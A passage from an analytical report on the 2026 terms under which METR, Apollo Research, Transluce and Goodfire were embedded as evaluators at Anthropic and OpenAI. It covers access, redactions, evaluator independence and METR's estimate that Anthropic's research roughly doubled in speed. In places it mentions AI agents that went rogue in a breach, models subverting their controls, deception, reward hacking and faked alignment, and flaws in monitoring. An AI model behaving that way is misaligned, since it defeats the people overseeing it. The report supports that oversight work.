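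The pilot with four companies was the first of its kind, which helps explain some of its terms, such as letting companies leave. A company that doesn't know what evaluators will ask for, or whether they can keep its information confidential, may join only if it can withdraw. METR says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### The case that the terms are too weak

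Many readers thought that METR had accepted too little at OpenAI. On the forum LessWrong, where METR's report is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense," because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR next time. This commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for incidents above a certain severity.

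The claim about independence goes too far, because METR reached its own conclusions, contradicted the usual account of the agents' motives and listed the weaknesses of its evidence at length. But the reader was right about METR's dependence, which METR itself describes. OpenAI was also able to tell the public that independent researchers had examined the incident, and many people who heard this would not have known that the inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

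Trade secrets don't seem to justify all of these limits. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, also makes the comparison with nuclear plants, and adds aircraft, in the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to keep details of the main model's training from the public, but a weaker reason to stop three researchers working in OpenAI's own offices from asking whether that training caused the problem.

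Weak terms may also last longer than they should. METR called the breach inquiry an "excellent precedent," meaning that other developers should let outsiders investigate too. But another developer could cite the inquiry, offer the same six days and seven questions, and say it had matched the industry's best practice.

The arguments for leniency are stronger for a first review than for a second. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI now know what METR asks for and how it handles their secrets, so they have much less need for the option to withdraw silently. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Removing the silent exit from that round would be an easy improvement, since it would require no extra access to models or documents. It would not help with a company that expects a bad result and refuses to join.

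## The terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators inside

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, but they left most of the terms open. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The evaluators got more access than outsiders usually had before, but both companies kept some control over how much confidential evidence the public would see.

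### The open letter

Evaluators tried to set the terms before the companies did. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked every frontier developer to accept at least these conditions:

- No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
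- The evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- Each company should take in several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- The evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

The signatories also wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspace as the company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). They asked for contact with the board and protection from retaliation.

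A company could meet the condition on payment with a flat fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and still hire a different evaluator the following year because it disliked the report.

The forum has twelve member organizations, including METR. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them are too closely connected to each other, to the industry and to the same donors. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds help pay for METR.

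Few people have the skills for this work, so some overlap among evaluators is hard to avoid. But if four organizations share donors, former colleagues and assumptions about which risks matter, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

### The dispute over publication

Both companies had already publicly accepted the most important condition, evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

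The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at a second company while embedded at the first. This restriction would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but a ban on whole organizations would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having staff watch seems more harmful, because an employee is less likely to admit to a problem with a colleague listening.

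Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. For new firms that were still getting to know its models, it reserved the right to review and approve reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cut just the secret details, and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts.

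In these replies, the companies concede much of what Reuters reported. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, even if it is temporary. Even removing only secret details could take out important evidence. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company would want to hide from competitors how much AI speeds up its research, but that figure is some of the best evidence on whether AI might soon improve itself without people.

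### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

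Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive. METR's staff therefore see the information and tell the public their conclusions. This arrangement is sensible, but it only works if people have good reason to trust METR.

Anthropic listed what it looks for in an evaluator. Evaluators need to understand how tests go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share the values its developer is training into it. They also shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

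Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, require redactions, a power EconoTimes describes as covering certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a much broader power, under which Anthropic could remove "any non-public information."

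The broader wording matters because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. In that assessment, the first full one under the new access, Anthropic left METR's main conclusions unchanged but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise not to exercise editorial control and still leave readers unable to check most of the report's evidence.

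### Accenture and other evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biological risk evaluator SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

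Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, the day the open letter appeared. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator. Accenture could train far more evaluators than the nonprofits can.

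According to the headline of an earlier report that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying Accenture and said in the same announcement that evaluation shouldn't work this way. Anthropic also noted that nobody had settled on a system for funding independent evaluation. A fee alone would not break the open letter's conditions, provided it didn't depend on the findings.

The letter's condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet. Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. If it installs Claude for those clients, a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales. But Anthropic is probably a small customer for a company that size, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms, which presumably covers Accenture, seems a bigger problem than the fee, because readers of an approved report can't tell what the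 evaluator would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had also published its own terms of reference in September. These consisted of four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which was to give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it chose four organizations, each with its own task:

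- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.) METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
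- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ruled out questions about how training had produced the agents' behavior. The new task lets METR study this by sampling checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and reading records of what the model did during training. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that OpenAI selected.

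Apollo's assessment is organized around specific claims about safety. This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks earlier, which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify what a developer says about its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
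2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo could disprove the third claim by finding a single transcript that contradicts it. Finding none would prove less, because Apollo can't read everything and OpenAI's monitors may have missed the cases that matter. The first claim is harder to prove or disprove, since a reward that looks harmless to a person may still teach a model to deceive.

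Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI safer, but counting it as a fourth independent check would be misleading.

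### What the assessors can publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the contract in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a system is safe enough. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

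OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction seems harder to justify, because developers' own use of models that the public can't test is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI could have let Transluce publish its conclusions about such a model without describing how the model works.

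An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Someone with authority will therefore at least see the evidence, but an OpenAI body hears the final appeal.

Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

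Apollo's rules about conversations are stricter. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published as fact, and looking for a second source is also good practice.

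The rules on whom Apollo can talk to are more worrying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees for these conversations in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But someone who wanted to report a problem in confidence would have to let the company know first, which would deter many of the people assessors most need to hear from.

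Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In a post on X about the program, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

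OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for publication, including "responsible disclosure periods," which let OpenAI request a delay. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system, because someone could exploit it before OpenAI fixes it. It makes much less sense for a conclusion that training rewards deception, because publishing that gives an attacker little to use.

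These terms give evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Mowshowitz, who praises OpenAI's choice of assessors, reaches the same conclusion about the program. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise. The pilots are also short. Charnock and colleagues had recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

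### The terms side by side

| | METR at Anthropic | Newer firms at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as the company's own risk team | Less than METR has | Whatever OpenAI agrees to for each assessment; no internal Slack |
| Control over conclusions | No veto | Anthropic reviews and approves reports | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
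| Control over evidence | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | Covered by the same approval | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Saying what is missing | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Covered by the same approval | Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | No money, but free use of models | Anthropic pays Accenture | No money for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

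As of early December, Google, Meta and xAI did not appear to have published comparable terms. Hassabis and Musk publicly supported embedding evaluators in September, and the heads of all three companies' parent groups signed the White House Accord. Google and Meta came closest in METR's pilot early in the year, when they shared internal models and private information and approved what METR could disclose. xAI was not part of the pilot, though it has a testing agreement with the US government's center.

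### METR's own conditions

METR published its principles for working with AI companies in October 2026. The most useful one lets METR disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the earlier pilot, METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

The new condition makes it riskier for a company to cut something important, since METR can say publicly that it did. But readers still can't judge the missing evidence. They have to trust METR's judgment when it concludes that a risk is low, and they have little basis for deciding who is right if the company disputes a finding that a risk is high.

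In return for access, METR agrees to keep secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Companies have some reason to worry that their secrets could be stolen from evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organization that holds several rivals' secrets is an attractive target. The risk is much lower when evaluators work on company hardware, so fear of theft is a poor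 reason to limit what they can see there.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei cited banking as a precedent in September, and Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners in its October statement. US examiners have long worked inside the largest banks, reading internal records and talking to staff throughout the year. METR's staff do similar daily work, but their legal position is very different.

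Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, whereas a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, appoints the examiners for national banks.

Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss an examiner who finds too much.

Examiners can also compel answers. US law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR can ask Anthropic for information, and if Anthropic refuses, METR can tell the public that its findings are limited. A banker who lies to an examiner can go to prison, and METR has no comparable threat. Bank regulators have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, however, so Gyges overstates their powers in writing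 that they will send employees to prison.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, so the public usually learns little about what an examiner found unless the agency takes formal action. That secrecy is tolerable because the agency can act on the findings itself. METR can't, so most of its power comes from publishing, and redactions weaken it more than they would a regulator.

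Banking also suggests that industry money is not the main problem. Banks pay most of the cost of the Comptroller's office through compulsory fees, which a bank can't withhold over a report it dislikes. A bank can sometimes change regulators by converting its charter, but US law restricts this for banks under serious enforcement action. No similar law restricts Anthropic from replacing Accenture. OpenAI has borrowed a smaller feature of banking for its protocols, "cool off periods" like the waiting period for some senior examiners.

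### How independent is METR?

Gyges answers "No" to the question in that essay's title. The essay appeared on September 16, before Anthropic had published any terms, so its objections are more about METR itself than about the contract.

The most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

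Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organization that METR grew out of, and later funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR but says there is no proof.

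Finally, METR had only about 35 employees, far too few to watch a company with thousands. This is the easiest problem to fix, because METR raised $71 million over the summer and the months before it. But six people can't follow everything that happens at Anthropic, so they have to choose what to examine and will miss things.

METR addresses some of this in its conflict of interest policy and its account of its funding. It says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees or at their direction. It names many donors, including The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute.

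These rules deal well with direct payment, but the ban on donations covers employees of frontier developers, and Gyges's complaint is mostly about investors. Disclosure is also less useful for friendships than for money, because a reader who knows that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic still can't tell whether the evaluator softened a sentence or avoided a question because of them.

METR's record is evidence against the idea that it just does what companies want. It has published flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, and in October it reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after a three-week test with a Redwood Research employee. This evidence is limited, because a company can welcome criticism of a system it can fix and still resist a finding that would delay a product. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR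 could do this without any company's permission, and the firm could also check whether the staff METR sends to Anthropic have friends or former partners there.

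## METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and the redacted evidence

METR's personal and financial ties to Anthropic would matter less if readers could check its work there. METR published its first full assessment under the new access on November 5, 2026, but readers can check only part of it. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, a company's abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of the risks, and customers of the public product can't see this happening.

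### What METR did at Anthropic

The work ran from August 12 to October 29, starting before Amodei publicly promised to let evaluators in. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, employees' use of AI, and the computing power used to train models. They also had the results of employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

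Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also used the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which is more informative than a release date because a model can help with research for months before customers see it, and some models are never sold. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

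As usual, METR took no payment, and it used most of its free credits from Anthropic to analyze data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The review seems an adequate remedy for one person's conflict, but Anthropic can offer jobs to any evaluator who impresses it.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The figures would have been useful because they are harder to embellish than a statement of priorities. METR could at least disclose that the check had been planned, whereas a company could have left METR's earlier four-company pilot without the public knowing.

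### An index for comparing old and new models

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

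The estimate relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to deal with a common problem in tracking progress. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can't show further improvement, so a trend over several years has to combine old, easy tests with new, hard ones. The index does this by estimating an ability score for every model and a difficulty score for every benchmark together, based on which models do well on which tests. In its basic form, it predicts that a model will get this share of a benchmark right:

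1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. If s is 1, one more unit of ability raises its score from 50% to 73%. But for a model already three units above the difficulty, another unit raises the score only from 95% to 98%. A few badly written questions could hide a gain that small. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this is a problem for the company's newest models.

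METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. In the main results below, 1 means no change from the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
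| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means that in the year after October 2025, Anthropic made as much progress as it previously made in nearly two years. The confidence interval makes this look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, and it assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty. Ability has no natural unit, so this assumption determines whether a gain among today's strongest models counts as larger or smaller than a similar-looking gain two years ago. Other reasonable assumptions gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

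METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's scores had been rising by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the pace is 1.9 times as fast, but it would be only 1.4 times as fast if the normal pace was 13.5 points. But the scores of newer unreleased models made METR think a lasting change was more plausible than a single jump. Someone following public releases could not have seen this evidence at the time.

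METR's staff did not all agree on "about twice," and those who did relied partly on evidence that readers can't see. Someone with only the published analyses could reasonably believe the speed-up was smaller, but would find it harder to argue that there was none, since even the lowest estimate is above 1.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80% of it. At that share, AI would have added 0.8 of the old rate of improvement if the rate doubled, but only about a quarter of the old rate if the true speed-up was 1.3 times. The size of AI's effect is therefore considerably less certain than the 80% figure might suggest, and METR calls that figure substantially uncertain too.

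METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

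Employees who answered informal Slack polls with emoji said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still be bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

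Even if the employees were right, Anthropic's research would not be going 12 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. In a July note on researchers' productivity at Anthropic, METR (2026) guessed that research overall would go twice as fast when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.55 (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2), and a twelvefold gain for researchers would make research overall about four times as fast. That exceeds the highest rate METR said would not surprise it, so either the employees overestimated their gains or the benefits shrink faster than this formula implies.

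METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life," or early hints that it soon might. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the more alarming reading that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

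The lack of visible bottlenecks is a reason for concern, but it doesn't support much confidence in that date. When one part of a process speeds up, another that used to keep pace can become a bottleneck. If AI makes writing experiments ten times faster, for instance, researchers may all end up waiting for the same chips.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the material it saw but could not describe publicly included:

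- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Algorithmic progress usually means getting the same ability from less computing power. These estimates would be especially useful because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic was improving its models faster without such growth, most of the gain presumably came from better methods and data, and the estimates would be the most direct way to check. METR also saw no obvious bottlenecks, but readers can't see the details behind this finding either.

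The assessment also gives no figures for how much each stage of training sped up or for AI's share at each stage. METR says its table and the notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Readers can still run public benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released, fit their own trend and check whether it bends after October 2025. They can also see how much METR's published estimate changes with its assumptions. Estimating AI's share of the speed-up depends more on judgment and internal evidence, so readers can't check it the same way. METR acknowledges that this leaves the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

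METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Seeing the evidence might therefore not settle the matter. But its ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem, because other experts might have interpreted it differently. Anthropic could have corrected METR if it had misread a simple measurement, but a conclusion that depends on weighing ambiguous evidence benefits from review by people with different assumptions.

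Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy on scaling up models, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This is a better reason than most claims of commercial secrecy. Describing the methods that sped up Anthropic's research could help its rivals speed up too, which could worsen the problem METR was investigating. Amodei has argued that the whole industry should slow down. But the argument for withholding methods is much stronger than the argument for withholding measurements. A rival that learned Anthropic's rate of algorithmic progress would know how far behind it was, and perhaps where to invest, but would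 still have to find the improvements itself.

Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions is also weaker support than it might appear. When a company admits a security flaw, we can usually believe it because the admission is embarrassing. Rapid progress is worrying for safety, but it also attracts customers and investors, so Anthropic could benefit from agreeing with that finding.

METR criticized the redactions even though it noted that criticizing them could affect its future access to companies, which is some evidence of its independence.

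### Had research already doubled in speed by August?

Alongside the assessment, METR published a shorter review of Anthropic's August risk report. The review covered the section on automated research and development, and METR could compare the public version with a private one.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less definite in private. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

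METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators that Anthropic tracks. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

METR seems right about this. The public sentence fits Anthropic's best guess, and the company had a reason to favor a lower number. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 is little evidence that the true number is below 2. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when it privately considered one plausible. The caveat would have revealed very little to competitors.

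The wording matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's evaluators agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but they think those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that sets its own threshold, measures itself against it and writes the public summary has several chances to resolve a close call in its own favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

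METR had found weaker reasoning in Anthropic's previous risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said the evidence in the February report was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no." It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

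By August, Anthropic was quantifying partial acceleration, the possibility it had overlooked in February. Its estimates had also risen quickly. In the system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic had put the overall gain "well short of" a factor of 2. These figures are not perfectly comparable with METR's, which measure how fast the models improve on graded tasks, but they point in the same direction.

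Readers learned about the private wording nearly four months after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven or eight months. A review that would once have been reasonably prompt could now describe models the company has already replaced.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the British member of Parliament who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who leads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete assessment by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

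On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted material. White (2026) replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions and did not go through them individually. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

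Byrne answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee whose job is to scrutinize AI (Byrne, 2026). He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds White gave. A confidential copy would help other developers only if someone leaked it or the committee published it. Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the evidence on similar terms. Members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to understand it, which is a reason to share it with the advisers too.

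Neither side has mentioned compulsion, but select committees of the House of Commons can "send for persons, papers and records," so this one could order White to appear or to produce documents. If White refused, the committee could not impose a penalty itself. It could report the refusal to the House, which can find someone in contempt but has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 the House admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

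The power is also of little use against people and documents in the United States, where both Anthropic and METR are based. It can work when someone who has the documents is in London. In 2018 a Commons committee forced the founder of Six4Three, an American app company, to hand over internal Facebook documents while he was there. A California court had sealed them, but the committee published many of them less than two weeks later.

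That case gives Anthropic a legitimate reason to worry about handing over a copy, because a committee can publish what it holds. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members and advisers read the report only at its London office. A law could instead require sealed copies to go to a regulator that must keep them secret, but Byrne's committee has no such arrangement.

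## European Union law and Britain's voluntary system

The European Union already has a regulator that can demand a developer's confidential records and must keep them secret. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to require developers of the most capable AI models to answer questions and let it test their models, and to fine developers that refuse. Britain has no equivalent law, and its AI Security Institute tests models only when developers agree.

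### What the Commission can demand

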